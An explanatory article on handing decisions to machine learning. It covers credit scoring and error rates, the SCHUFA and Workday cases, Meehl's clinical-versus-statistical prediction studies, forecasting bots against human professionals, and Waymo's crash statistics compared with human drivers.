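# Delegating Decisions to Machine Learning, from Driving to Targeting: Can Machines Be Trusted over People?

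## What it means to hand a decision to a machine

Automated decision-making is the use of software to make decisions that a person would otherwise make, such as whether an applicant gets a loan, whether a shadow on a scan needs a biopsy, or whether a car should brake. Much of this software now uses machine learning, a family of methods in which a program derives its rule from many past cases. As of 2026, such systems drive taxis, read scans, score defendants, flag benefit claims, and propose people and buildings as military targets. Some advocates hold that these systems deserve more trust than the drivers, doctors, judges and analysts whose work they take over.

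*Artificial Intelligence* (Braun, 2019), a working paper from the Institute for Advanced Studies in Vienna, describes the practice as delegation, in which people hand decisions, partly or completely and often through other people or companies, to models that run automatically. Most of the difficulty lies in partial delegation. A bank that buys a credit score from an agency has delegated part of its decision, even if an employee signs the refusal letter, and establishing how much takes some work.

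### From examples to an action

Suppose a lender wants to know which applicants will fail to repay. The older way to automate this is to write the rules by hand. A credit officer and a programmer agree, for instance, to refuse anyone who has missed two payments in the past year or whose debts exceed half a year's income. Anyone can read such a rule, and an applicant refused under it can find out exactly why.

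With machine learning, the lender instead gathers records of perhaps 50,000 old loans. Each record holds the facts the lender had when the borrower applied and what happened afterwards. Lit Hub's *Autonomous Everything*, an extract from a 2018 book by the security technologist Bruce Schneier, describes the method as giving a computer an enormous amount of data and telling it when it is doing better or worse.

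In one of the simplest versions, the model multiplies each fact by a weight, adds everything into a total z, and converts the total into a score between 0 and 1 with the formula 1/(1 + e^(−z)). Suppose that

z = −3 + 1.2 × (missed payments) + 2 × (debts as a share of yearly income).

An applicant with two missed payments and debts equal to half a year's income has z = 0.4 and a score of 0.60, which the lender reads as a 60 per cent chance of default. Without the missed payments, the same applicant would score 0.12.

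The weights come from training. The program starts with arbitrary weights, computes a score for an old loan, compares it with what the borrower did, and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that would have made the error smaller. It repeats this across all the records many times, until the errors stop shrinking. The developers then test the model on loans they kept out of training, because a model can fit its training examples closely and still do badly on new ones. The large neural networks that read scans or steer cars work on the same principle, but they take in pixels instead of facts about a borrower and have millions or billions of weights.

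To turn scores into decisions, the lender also has to pick a threshold above which it refuses a loan. If the threshold is 0.3, the lender refuses the applicant with a score of 0.60 and lends to the one with 0.12. So people still choose which old cases to include, what counts as a bad outcome, and where to set the threshold, all before the first applicant appears.

A learned rule differs from a hand-written one in what it can take into account. *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a judgment of the Court of Justice of the European Union about the German credit agency SCHUFA, explains that scoring assumes a person will probably behave as people with comparable characteristics did. A score of 0.60 therefore describes borrowers who resembled the applicant on the recorded facts. A new job that starts next month doesn't affect the score unless the records have a column for upcoming jobs.

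Learned rules can also be hard to interpret. Schneier argues in the Lit Hub extract that people may find it impossible to understand what these programs do because the programs in effect write themselves. That is too strong for the model above, which has two weights and a constant, but fairer for a large network, where a single weight means little on its own. Secrecy can also keep the person concerned from understanding a rule, however simple the mathematics. SCHUFA told the woman who complained about it her score and roughly how it calculates scores, but cited trade secrecy in refusing to disclose which elements it used and how much each one counted.

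### Counting the errors

Imagine that the lender scores 1,000 applicants, and that someone knows how each loan would turn out. The numbers here are invented.

| | Would default | Would repay | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged (score above the threshold) | 80 | 90 | 170 |
| Not flagged | 20 | 810 | 830 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

The base rate is the share of true cases in the whole population, here 100 defaulters in 1,000, or 10 per cent. The miss rate, or false negative rate, is the share of true cases that the system fails to flag, here 20 of 100, or 20 per cent. The false alarm rate, or false positive rate, is the share of harmless cases that it flags, here 90 of 900, or 10 per cent. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are true cases. Here it is 80 of 170, about 47 per cent, so more than half of the people the lender refuses would have repaid.

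A false alarm rate of 10 per cent and a precision of 47 per cent both reflect the same 90 wrongly flagged people, and a vendor can truthfully advertise whichever figure sounds better. Precision also depends on the base rate. If only ten of the 1,000 people were going to default, the same two error rates would give a precision of about 7 per cent. This effect matters a great deal in the search for terrorists. Overall accuracy is an even worse guide. The model in the table classifies 890 of the 1,000 people correctly, whereas a model that flagged nobody would classify 900 correctly.

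Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error and increases the other. If the lender raises it, the system might flag 60 of the defaulters and only 27 of the good payers. The false alarm rate falls to 3 per cent and precision rises to 69 per cent, but the miss rate doubles to 40 per cent. The better setting depends on how bad an unpaid loan is compared with an undeserved refusal, which no amount of training data can determine.

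In practice the lender never sees the whole table. Because it refuses the 170 flagged applicants, it never learns that 90 of them would have repaid. It sees only 20 defaults among 830 loans, a rate of 2.4 per cent, and may well conclude that the model is excellent.

### Degrees of delegation

How much a machine decides depends largely on what happens when the person overseeing it does nothing. If the system only advises, nothing happens. A radiologist, for example, reads the scan, forms a view, and treats the software's mark as a second opinion. If the system proposes a default, the person still has to confirm it, but can do so with a click and usually has to give a reason for rejecting it. Other systems act unless someone stops them. A car may steer and brake while its driver watches, and a driver who has stopped paying attention has in effect consented to what it does. The most autonomous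 systems act with nobody able to intervene in time, as when a driverless taxi enters a junction or a program trades shares within milliseconds.

A decision support system is software that ranks or recommends options while a person formally decides. Human review is a broader term for any arrangement in which a person must approve the system's proposals or can overrule them.

Official definitions tend to cover only the far end of this scale. According to the Lit Hub extract, the US Department of Defense counts a weapon as autonomous if it both selects its target and fires without a human operator intervening. Software that proposes targets for an officer to approve falls outside that definition, even if the officer rarely rejects one.

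Surveys of British finance give some idea of how far organisations delegate decisions to machines. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026) reports on a survey it ran with the Financial Conduct Authority, a market regulator. Autonomous trading remains limited even though most firms use AI, according to Jakubowski's article on the survey, *UK financial firms hold back on autonomous AI trading despite 86% adoption* (2026). A Chinese news report on the same survey, 凤凰网财经's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), says that 80 per cent of the firms had deployed AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks, but only 2 per cent gave them a high degree of autonomy. Automated decision-making of some kind is much more common. It was involved in 55 per cent of AI uses in the survey's 2024 edition, according to techUK's *New findings from BoE and FCA survey on AI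 adoption* (2024).

The 2026 figures are rough, since only about 100 firms completed the survey and they described themselves. A firm can also honestly report low autonomy if an employee approves everything its software proposes, even though this is hard to tell apart from having no human approval at all.

### When advice settles the matter

The primary decision is the one that settles what happens to someone, as opposed to advice that a person weighs independently. Job titles and signatures do not reliably show who makes it, and the SCHUFA case was a dispute over that question. A lender refused a loan to a woman, called OQ in the court papers, after SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. SCHUFA argued that it only sent information to its contractual partners, who made the actual decisions.

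Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. According to the legal commentary site Verfassungsblog (2023), it was undisputed that the article covers decisions to grant credit and that SCHUFA, a German credit agency, produces its scores automatically. It was less clear whether a score, as distinct from the bank's refusal, is a decision.

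The CJEU held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision when the score plays a determining role in whether a bank grants a loan. The German court that referred the case had found that banks refuse a consumer's loan application in almost all cases when the score is insufficient. The judges also reasoned that, if scoring did not count as a decision, an applicant could not demand an explanation from the agency, which would officially have decided nothing, and the bank could not supply one because it generally lacks the information. Scoring of this kind is therefore unlawful unless an exception applies, such as the person's explicit consent or a national law with suitable safeguards.

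The factual finding concerned only low scores. A bank may still weigh a good score against other things it knows. If so, the machine mainly decides whom to refuse, while people still mainly decide whom to approve.

Schneier makes a more general version of the argument. If judges all follow an algorithm's bail recommendations because they believe it is less biased than they are, or a doctor never contradicts the software for fear of a malpractice suit, then the algorithm is, in the words of the Lit Hub extract, "as good as autonomous". This seems right for the cases he describes, where people agree for reasons unrelated to the merits. But agreement alone is weaker evidence than he suggests, since two competent doctors who read the same scan separately will also agree most of the time. The test is whether the person would have noticed a wrong answer, which takes time, separate information and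 some freedom to disagree. A reviewer who has all three can still miss a wrong answer because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking even when other evidence contradicts it.

Software can also make the primary decision by controlling what reaches the person. Suppose a program ranks 500 job applications and a recruiter carefully reads the top 20. The recruiter decides about only those 20 applicants, because the ranking has already eliminated the other 480.

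### The decisions delegated by 2026

Schneier's 2018 list already included credit scores, eligibility for government services, X-rays, and bail, sentencing and parole. The uses have since spread, and they fall at different points on the scale. Driverless taxis act alone within the areas where they operate. Diagnostic software mostly advises a doctor or sorts the queue of scans, and risk scores go to a judge who is free to ignore them. Benefit agencies use models to choose which claimants to investigate, police forces use them to match faces against watch lists, and armed forces use them to propose targets. In all three cases, an official formally takes the next step.

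Consumer credit is the most automated of the decisions that people once made at a desk. Upstart, an American company whose software assesses borrowers for lenders, said in its May 2026 results release that more than 90 per cent of its loans were fully automated, with no human intervention by Upstart. The company's figure covers only loans made, so it excludes applicants who did not get one.

A US court is now considering who makes the decision when software screens job applicants. Workday sells software that, among other things, measures how well an application matches a job. The plaintiff in *Mobley v. Workday* alleges that the software blocked him from more than 100 jobs before employers had considered him, according to *Workday accused of AI bias in job screening, faces California lawsuit* (Hale, 2026). *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice* (Sellers, 2026)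 reports that a federal judge declined to throw out the discrimination claims. On 10 November 2026, Workday asked the court to stop applicants from suing as a group. *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) quotes the company describing itself, in nearly the same terms SCHUFA used, as "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge".

More than 15,000 people have joined the age discrimination claim. Workday argues that for the overwhelming majority there is no evidence that its features scored them, and that recruiters at each employer choose whom to reject. It adds that applicants describe the same outcomes, rejection or silence, at the 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and at nearly 500 that had not. Most job applications end in rejection or silence anyway, so this comparison is weaker than it looks. A better one would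 test whether the rates of rejection and silence differed between the two groups of employers, and for which applicants. The court has not yet ruled on these arguments, and a hearing is due on 9 March 2027.

### What to ask of a delegated decision

Braun criticizes work on "responsible AI" for concentrating on improving automated decisions and neglecting when, why, and how people should delegate them. To judge the choice to delegate in a particular case, one must first understand the primary decision that was delegated, as it works in practice rather than as the contract or manual describes it.

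The human benchmark is the measured performance of people on the same task. A machine that misses 20 per cent of the cases it should catch may be much worse than people or much better, depending on how many they miss. The comparison is fair only if the people and the machine judge similar cases. If loan officers see only the difficult applications that the software passes on to them, their error rate can look worse than the software's even if they are the better judges.

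Whether errors are noticed matters as much as how many there are. If a taxi hits a cyclist, someone is hurt and there is probably a police report. Mistakes about the 90 good payers in the table, or about an applicant ranked 300th, leave no such evidence. When mistakes stay hidden, nobody can correct the model, and its record may look good only because no one has checked for errors.

Last, someone has to answer for any harm the decision causes. Philosophers and lawyers speak of a responsibility gap when a machine causes harm and no person seems to deserve the blame. Some gaps may be real, because nobody could have foreseen what the system did. Others arise because organisations divide up the work, so the supplier of a score can say the customer made the decision, and the customer can say it relied on the score.

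## The claim that machines judge better than people

The case for trusting machines begins with the inconsistency of human judgment. A radiologist may read the same scan differently on a Monday morning and a Friday night, and two judges may treat the same defendant differently. A model with fixed weights gives the same facts the same score every time, however long it runs. An organisation can test it on thousands of old cases in an afternoon and count the errors, which is hardly practical with a person. When engineers fix a fault, they can fix it in every copy at once. Advocates therefore need to show only that machines err less than people do and that their errors are easier to find and fix. Some apply this argument to driving, where it depends on crash statistics. Others apply it to war, arguing that robots could fight more lawfully than soldiers.

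These advantages come with conditions. A consistent model repeats a fault in every similar case, while the errors of a hundred judges partly cancel out. Measuring errors requires knowing how the cases turned out, and a lender never learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid. Correcting a model takes continuing work that often isn't done. The computer scientist Benjamin Recht notes in *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (2025) that medical risk assessments may stay the same for decades although they become ineffective within years.

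### Meehl's comparison

The main evidence for the claim dates back to 1954, when the American psychologist Paul Meehl published *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, a book about two ways of using information about a person to make a prediction. A professional can make the prediction by judgement, which is the clinical method, or it can come from a formula or a table of past rates, which is the statistical method. Meehl asked only how to combine the information. People could still collect it, and a formula could use an interviewer's ratings as readily as a test score.

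About 20 studies had compared statistical prediction with human judgement by then. *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996) reports that the statistical method did as well or better in every one. The earliest was a 1928 study of 3,000 parolees from three Illinois prisons. The sociologist Ernest Burgess listed 21 factors, such as age, type of offence and earlier offences, and gave each man one point for every factor that experts considered favourable. Of the 68 men with at least 16 points, only one reoffended, while 19 of the 25 men with fewer than five points did.

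Prison psychiatrists also made predictions about the parolees. By Recht's account, one was correct for 30 per cent of the men he expected to violate parole, and another for 51 per cent. Burgess's tally, with a cut-off of ten points, was also correct for 51 per cent, so about half the men it flagged kept to their parole. For men expected to succeed, Recht reports that the tally was correct for 86 per cent and the psychiatrists for 85 and 80 per cent, whereas Grove and Meehl put the psychiatrists slightly ahead. The psychiatrists had an easier task, because they left a sizable share of the men undecided, while the tally covered everyone.

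A 1943 study by Sarbin is harder to explain away. It compared college counsellors' predictions of new students' grades with those of an equation that used only an aptitude test score and the high school record. The counsellors had both of those, plus interview notes, personality and vocational tests, and an eight-page form on matters such as hobbies and whether the student had a quiet place to study. They then interviewed each student themselves. They did as well as the equation for women but worse for men, where the equation explained 8 percentage points more of the variance in grades.

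The widest gap in accuracy that Grove and Meehl describe comes from a 1941 study of electroshock therapy for schizophrenia. Wittman built a scale from 30 items and compared its predictions with those of the psychiatric staff for 343 patients. Of the patients who went into remission, the scale correctly predicted 90 per cent and the psychiatrists 52 per cent. Across all five grades of outcome, the scale was right for roughly 81 per cent of patients and the psychiatrists for roughly 45 per cent. The staff also judged the outcomes, which probably made their own predictions look more accurate. Many of the 30 items were themselves psychiatric impressions, some of them highly interpretive, so the scale still relied on the psychiatrists' observations and replaced only their weighing of them.

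### Crude formulas and 136 studies

The psychologist Robyn Dawes, in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), showed that the weights in a linear model matter surprisingly little. Dawes called a model proper if its weights are the ones that best predict the outcome in the available data, and improper if somebody chose them in another way, for instance by making them all equal. Dawes presented evidence that even improper models beat clinical intuition when the task is to predict a number from other numbers.

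His best-known example predicts whether a couple is happy by comparing how often they have sex with how often they argue. *The surprising power of simple predictions* (Harford, 2026) reports that in a colleague's data, all 12 unhappy couples argued more often than they had sex, and 28 of 30 happy couples did the reverse. The rule sorted 40 of 42 couples correctly. The sample is small and the example has no human judge to compare with the rule, so it shows only that a crude formula can work. It can work partly because equal weights don't fit the accidents of a small sample, as weights estimated from a few dozen cases do. The formula still depends on someone knowing that sex and arguments are the things to count.

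The largest test of Meehl's claim is *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (2000), a meta-analysis by Grove, Zald and colleagues that pooled 136 studies of health and human behaviour. The studies contained 617 comparisons between people and mechanical methods. The people ranged from untrained judges to medical specialists, and the methods from a single cut-off to early artificial intelligence. The meta-analysis included only studies in which both sides judged the same individuals and the formula used no information that the people lacked, though in most of the studies the people had more.

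Some studies reported correlations and others the share of correct predictions, so the team converted the results to a common scale and took the median difference in each study. They counted a study as a win for one side if the difference was at least as large as the gap between 50 and 60 per cent correct. Grove and Meehl, who published the tally in advance, report 64 wins for the mechanical methods, 64 approximate ties and eight wins for people. On average, the mechanical predictions were about 10 per cent more accurate. Training and experience made little or no difference. The eight studies that favoured people had no profession or subject in common, so they did not indicate where people might do better. A later meta-analysis by Ægisdóttir and colleagues (2006), which Recht summarises, covered 48 predictions and found that 52 per cent favoured statistics, 38 per cent were comparable and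 10 per cent favoured clinicians.

Nearly half of the 136 studies were ties. Grove and Meehl think it fair to count ties in the formula's favour because formulas usually cost less. That is reasonable if cost is the only other consideration, but a parole board might prefer a person who is equally accurate and can also hear an objection. The studies also provide little evidence about machines that gather their own information, such as a car that must first recognise a pedestrian. The evidence on the narrower job of combining a fixed set of facts into a prediction is among the most consistent in social science.

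### Why averages favour the formula

Recht argues that the result follows almost by definition from how researchers keep score. Suppose ten parolees have identical records, and seven of them will reoffend. A common way to grade such predictions is the Brier score, (p − y)², where p is the predicted probability and y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better. If a formula assigns the same p to all ten men, its average score is

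0.7 × (1 − p)² + 0.3 × p²,

which is smallest at p = 0.7, the actual rate in the group, where it equals 0.21. Now suppose a psychiatrist senses differences among the men that have nothing to do with the outcome, and declares seven certain to reoffend and three certain not to. The psychiatrist has the overall rate exactly right, but will score 0.42 on average, twice as bad.

For any set of records and any scoring rule fixed in advance, the best prediction for people with identical data depends only on how often the outcome occurs among them. A table of past rates estimates that frequency well if the future resembles the past. Recht calls the contest between people and machines a rigged game because the choice to judge by averages determines which method is best.

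"Rigged" seems a little strong. A patient choosing between two surgeons would also want to know their records, and the fact that every patient is unique would be a poor reason to ignore them. Recht's objection to what goes into the score is stronger. Doctors and judges often weigh benefits that the scoring leaves out, so a formula can win on the measured outcome while doing worse on the rest. The argument for formulas also covers only questions with a short list of possible answers and data that a machine can read. Meehl thought clinical expertise was indispensable for open-ended questions, and he never proposed eliminating clinicians.

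### The broken leg

Meehl himself raised the most famous objection. Suppose a table shows that Professor Glotz goes to the cinema on 90 per cent of Fridays, but this Friday Glotz has a broken leg. Anyone who knows about the leg will lower the prediction to nearly zero, while the table, which does not account for injuries, still gives 90 per cent. When a person knows a decisive fact that the formula lacks, the person should overrule the formula.

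People too readily claim exceptions like the broken leg. Meehl's answer was to count how often such claims are right. In an invented example, Glotz goes on 90 of 100 Fridays, so someone who follows the table and always predicts a visit is right 90 times. A friend follows the table except on 12 Fridays when something seems different, and on those predicts that Glotz will stay home. If Glotz stays home on eight of the 12, the friend is right 94 times in all. If he stays home on only four, the friend is right 86 times and would have done better to follow the table every time. When all errors count equally, overruling a yes-or-no prediction helps only if the exceptions are right more than half the time. If a missed case is much worse than a false alarm, acting on weaker suspicions can make sense.

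In most of the 136 studies, the people had extra information that could have helped them spot exceptions. They generally gained little from it, which suggests that real exceptions are rare or that people confuse them with false ones. But studies of routine cases are poorly suited to detecting rare events, and a single missed exception can matter more than a percentage point of average accuracy. An organisation that wants to benefit from exceptions has to let its staff override the model and then check the results. If the same kind of exception recurs, the organisation can add a variable for it to the model's data.

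### Forecasters against bots

Newer systems can take account of some unusual facts that a fixed formula would miss, because a program built on a language model can read the news before it answers. Forecasting tournaments test this on events that haven't happened yet, so no one can look up the answers. The forecasting site Metaculus compares a team of ten professional forecasters, who have strong records on the site, with a team of the ten best bots. In spring 2026, according to *FutureEval Spring Results*, 173 bots answered 297 questions, such as how many cars Tesla would deliver in the first quarter, and the professionals answered 99 of them.

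*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the bot team's average score per question against the professionals in each round. Zero means the teams did equally well, and a negative score means the professionals did better.

| Round | Bot team's score | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Fourth quarter 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| First quarter 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
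| Second quarter 2025 | −20.03 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

The summer gap has a p-value of 0.935, which means that if the two teams were equally good, luck alone would produce a gap at least that large about 94 per cent of the time. This doesn't prove the teams are equal, but a lead that was clear in mid-2025 had almost disappeared a year later. Human professionals still held the top four places and six of the top ten, down from nine in the spring. The result also depends heavily on which bots are chosen. A team of all 274 bots scored −12.08, so a buyer who chose a bot at random would probably have done much worse than the headline result suggests.

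Another comparison uses superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. According to *AI forecasting in 2026*, the best language model as of October 2025 had a Brier score of 0.101 against the superforecasters' 0.081 (lower is better), though leading models had already passed the median member of the public. By July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the benchmark, judged that the models had probably caught up (*AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*). Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, disagreed. Its *Not So Fast* describes a question about the US central bank on which its forecasters rightly held steady while prominent news swayed other predictions, and argues that an AI anchored to market prices will change its forecast whenever the market moves.

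That is a sensible worry about one kind of bot, but it rests on one example, and the company concedes that its experience with clients is a small sample. The company also cites Metaculus as evidence that professionals lead "by a large margin", but the 2026 rounds no longer support this. Its point that tournament questions are short-term is stronger, since nobody has yet scored these systems on events ten years out. For most delegated decisions, though, superforecasters are too strict a benchmark. The relevant comparison is with the official or employee who would otherwise decide, and few of them are among the world's best forecasters.

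### Whether people trust machines more

People don't always choose a machine over a person, even after seeing it perform better. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports five experiments in which people could tie a cash reward to predictions by a statistical model, by another person or by themselves. Some participants first watched the model make predictions, including mistakes. They became less confident in it and less likely to choose it, even when they had watched it outperform the human. People lost confidence in the model faster than in a human forecaster who made the same mistake. Dietvorst and colleagues called this algorithm aversion.

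Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) found something close to the opposite, which they called algorithm appreciation. Their participants made an estimate, received advice and could then revise. In tasks that included forecasting the popularity of songs, participants moved their estimates further towards the advice when they believed it came from an algorithm than when they believed it came from people. Other researchers, when asked to guess the result, expected aversion to algorithms.

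The two findings are compatible. Dietvorst's participants turned away from a model after seeing its errors, whereas Logg's received advice without first seeing the algorithm fail. In Logg's experiments, the preference for the algorithm weakened when people had to choose between its estimate and their own. It also weakened among professional forecasters, whose accuracy suffered as a result. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2018) cites other experiments in which people gave more weight to experts' forecasts than to algorithms'. One would therefore expect a newcomer to rely on an untested system, and an experienced analyst who has seen it make mistakes to avoid it, perhaps more than its record justifies. These experiments predate the spread of chatbots, and daily use may have changed the pattern, since regular users see both many good answers and many mistakes.

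Dietvorst and colleagues report that people are more willing to use an imperfect model if they can modify its forecasts, even slightly. Allowing this may be an easy way for an organisation to get its staff to adopt a better method, provided the changes stay small. If the changes are large, staff can again override the model by claiming that a case is exceptional.

Organisations often decide how much to automate before anyone else can express a preference. Upstart's borrowers didn't decide that its lending would be almost fully automated, and the British financial firms that rarely gave their AI agents much autonomy in 2026 may have been as concerned about regulators and lawsuits as about accuracy. How much of a decision an institution automates is therefore weak evidence of how much the people affected trust the machine.

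Trust also depends on what people think a decision-maker was trying to do. In *Trusting machines versus humans. We must understand the difference*, the researcher César Hidalgo describes experiments in which he and his co-authors presented scenarios to more than 6,000 Americans. Half the participants read only about human actions and half only about machine actions, so nobody compared the two directly. In one scenario, a car swerves to avoid a falling tree and runs over a pedestrian. Participants judged this more harmful and less moral when the car was self-driving than when a human was driving. In another, an attempt to evacuate a town before a tsunami fails. Participants rated the human's action positively and the machine's negatively, and wanted to hire the human but not the machine.

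The pattern reversed, though only slightly, in cases of unfairness. Participants judged people more harshly than machines for plagiarising song lyrics and for bias in screening job applicants or admitting students. Hidalgo concludes that people judge humans by their intentions and machines by their outcomes, so the driver and the rescuer get credit for trying while the biased recruiter is blamed for meaning to be unfair. The scenarios were invented, and a family whose relative died in a crash might feel differently. If the rule holds, though, a machine that causes fewer deaths than people do may provoke more anger per death, and a biased screening program may provoke less anger than a biased recruiter, even if it rejects far more people.

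Hidalgo also warns that transparency can turn people against machines that would be an improvement, because people react so strongly to visible errors. The experiments he summarises suggest a partial remedy, since people who knew only the overall results tended to favour the model. But a company could use the same finding to justify publishing a flattering average and withholding individual failures. Outsiders then couldn't check whether the average was right or see whom the errors affected.

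## Driverless taxis and the human crash rate

A driverless taxi, or robotaxi, carries passengers with nobody in the driver's seat. The largest American operator is Waymo, owned by Alphabet, which began in 2009 as Google's self-driving car project and opened to the public in Phoenix in 2020. Waymo's cars are Level 4 on the industry's automation scale, meaning the software does all the driving, with no person ready to take over, but only in certain places and conditions. Most cars with automated features, including Teslas sold to consumers, still need a driver to watch the road.

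Machines and people are easier to compare at driving than at most other delegated decisions, because serious collisions rarely go unnoticed. Errors that don't end in a collision are much harder to count.

### How the car decides

A robotaxi carries cameras, radar and lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses. Neural networks trained on labelled scenes identify vehicles, people, cones and traffic lights and estimate each one's position and speed. The software combines this with a detailed stored map of the streets.

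The software then predicts what everything nearby will do. If a cyclist is approaching a parked van, it might give a probability of 0.9 to the cyclist waiting behind the van and 0.1 to the cyclist swinging out into the lane. Next it compares possible manoeuvres and penalises each for collision risk, breaking traffic rules, delay and discomfort. Overtaking at full speed would save two seconds but carries a 10 per cent chance of a conflict with the cyclist, so a sensibly tuned planner slows down. The car then steers or brakes, and the software repeats the process many times a second. Some developers now merge these steps into one large network, but the division into sensing, predicting and planning still helps to locate faults.

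People still assist driverless taxis remotely. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), defines remote assistance as information or advice that a distant human gives to a driverless vehicle. When the software can't interpret a scene, it sends a question to a human agent, who answers, and the software continues driving. Agents also help after accidents. In January 2026 a Waymo hit a child near a school in Santa Monica, California, causing minor injuries. An agent in Michigan called the emergency services and later gave the car directions to the kerb, according to the NTSB.

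### Waymo's figures

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo publishes its crash rates beside a human benchmark for the same areas. A crash counts as serious here if the police record an incapacitating injury or a death to anyone involved. All the rates are per million miles and include crashes regardless of who was at fault.

| Area | Miles (millions) | Serious crashes, Waymo | Serious crashes, people | Injury crashes, Waymo | Injury crashes, people |
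|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.56 | 1.95 |
| San Francisco | 82.4 | 0.02 | 0.39 | 0.67 | 6.71 |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 0.00 | 0.15 | 0.86 | 2.49 |
| Austin | 21.1 | 0.00 | 0.17 | 0.52 | 3.25 |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 0.00 | 0.22 | 0.81 | 6.44 |
| All | 271.3 | 0.01 | 0.21 | 0.67 | 3.77 |

Waymo's researchers calculate the human columns from police crash records and official estimates of miles driven. They include only passenger vehicles on the kinds of road the robotaxis use, which excludes freeways. They count crashed vehicles rather than crashes. If two cars each drive 100 miles and then collide, there has been one crash in 200 miles, but one crashed vehicle per 100 miles. The second rate is the one to compare with a robotaxi company's, because the company counts only its own cars' miles.

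They then correct for crashes that are not reported to the police. Federal researchers estimate that 32 per cent of injury crashes go unreported, so they divide the human benchmark by 0.68, which raises it by about 47 per cent. They do not correct the benchmark for serious crashes, which if anything makes human drivers look safer than they are.

The last step adjusts for where the robotaxis drive. Suppose people have six crashes per million miles in a city's centre and two in its suburbs, and do 80 per cent of their driving in the suburbs. Their average is 2.8 crashes per million miles. If robotaxis do 75 per cent of their driving in the centre, the fair benchmark is 0.75 × 6 + 0.25 × 2, or 5.0. Waymo can't make the same adjustment for time of day, because the official mileage figures are annual averages.

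### Three serious crashes

Waymo reports 55 fewer serious crashes than the benchmark predicts, or 94.82 per cent fewer. The predicted number is therefore about 58 (55 ÷ 0.9482), so the robotaxis had about three. Based on the figures by city, two were probably in San Francisco and one in Phoenix.

Luck could easily have changed the count of three crashes to one or six. Rare, independent events roughly follow the Poisson distribution, in which the probability of seeing k events when the long-run average is μ equals e^(−μ) × μ^k / k!. A 95 per cent interval contains the values of μ that are reasonably consistent with the observed count. With an average of 8.8, three or fewer crashes would happen only 2.5 per cent of the time. With an average of 0.6, three or more would be equally unlikely. The interval therefore runs from 0.6 to 8.8 crashes. The benchmark predicts 58, so the reduction is between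 85 and 99 per cent. Chance can't explain a gap that wide, although a single extra crash would have changed the estimated reduction from 95 to 93 per cent.

The interval accounts only for chance, but the count also depends on which crashes qualify. Waymo includes a crash if its federal report alleges a serious or fatal injury and a police report confirms it. If the police report hasn't arrived by publication, the case stays "unknown". The Machine Record's *A Waymo autonomous vehicle (Jaguar I-Pace) was involved in a crash* reproduces one federal report from June 2026, in which a speeding SUV hit a Waymo waiting at a red light in Scottsdale, Arizona. The SUV's driver went to hospital with serious injuries. Whether that crash is one of the three depends on how a police officer graded those injuries.

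The same arithmetic gives about 183 injury crashes of any severity, against 1,024 predicted. This comparison is much firmer, because the interval on 183 runs only from roughly 157 to 212. The reduction is largest for injury crashes between vehicles at intersections, with 15 against the benchmark's 404, and for those with pedestrians, with seven against 93. It is smallest for rear-end crashes, with 88 against 169, and the Waymo was probably in front in most of those 88.

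That last guess rests on Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos*, a review of 78 crashes between August 2025 and March 2026 that caused an injury or set off an airbag. Another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind in 48 of them, and somebody hit it from another direction in 24 others. Only the crash with the child in Santa Monica involved a moving Waymo hitting someone in circumstances where it might plausibly bear some blame. Waymo says the car braked from 17 to 6 miles per hour before the impact, faster than a human could have. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) is investigating whether the car should have been going more slowly so close to a school at drop-off time.

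### The insurers' count

Waymo chose the methods behind its own figures, so an outside check matters. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, published one in July 2026. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) starts from the federal reports that every operator of automated vehicles must file. These include incidents that no ordinary driver would report, such as a car scraping its underside while entering a parking lot.

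They reduced 1,692 records to 977 separate incidents, then dropped those that took place off public roads, under manual control or without a real crash. For each of the remaining 736, they read the company's description and asked whether a reasonable person would have told the police. They answered yes or maybe for 159, of which 64 involved Waymos with no human driver. Waymos drove about 50 million miles without a human driver between 2021 and 2024. In the same urban areas and years, people drove 222 billion miles and had 901,525 police-reported crashes.

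| Area | Waymo crashes | Waymo rate per million miles | Human rate per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 31 | 1.10 | 4.63 | −76% |
| San Francisco | 25 | 1.56 | 2.40 | −35% |
| Los Angeles | 6 | 1.16 | 4.01 | −71% |
| Austin | 2 | 3.60 | 3.48 | +3% |
| All | 64 | 1.28 | 4.06 | −68% |

The Austin sample is too small to show much, since two crashes in 555,000 miles are compatible with any rate from 0.4 to 13 per million miles. The overall result is reliable, with a 95 per cent interval of 60 to 75 per cent fewer crashes. Crashes that injured someone fell by 81 per cent, close to Waymo's own figure of 82 per cent.

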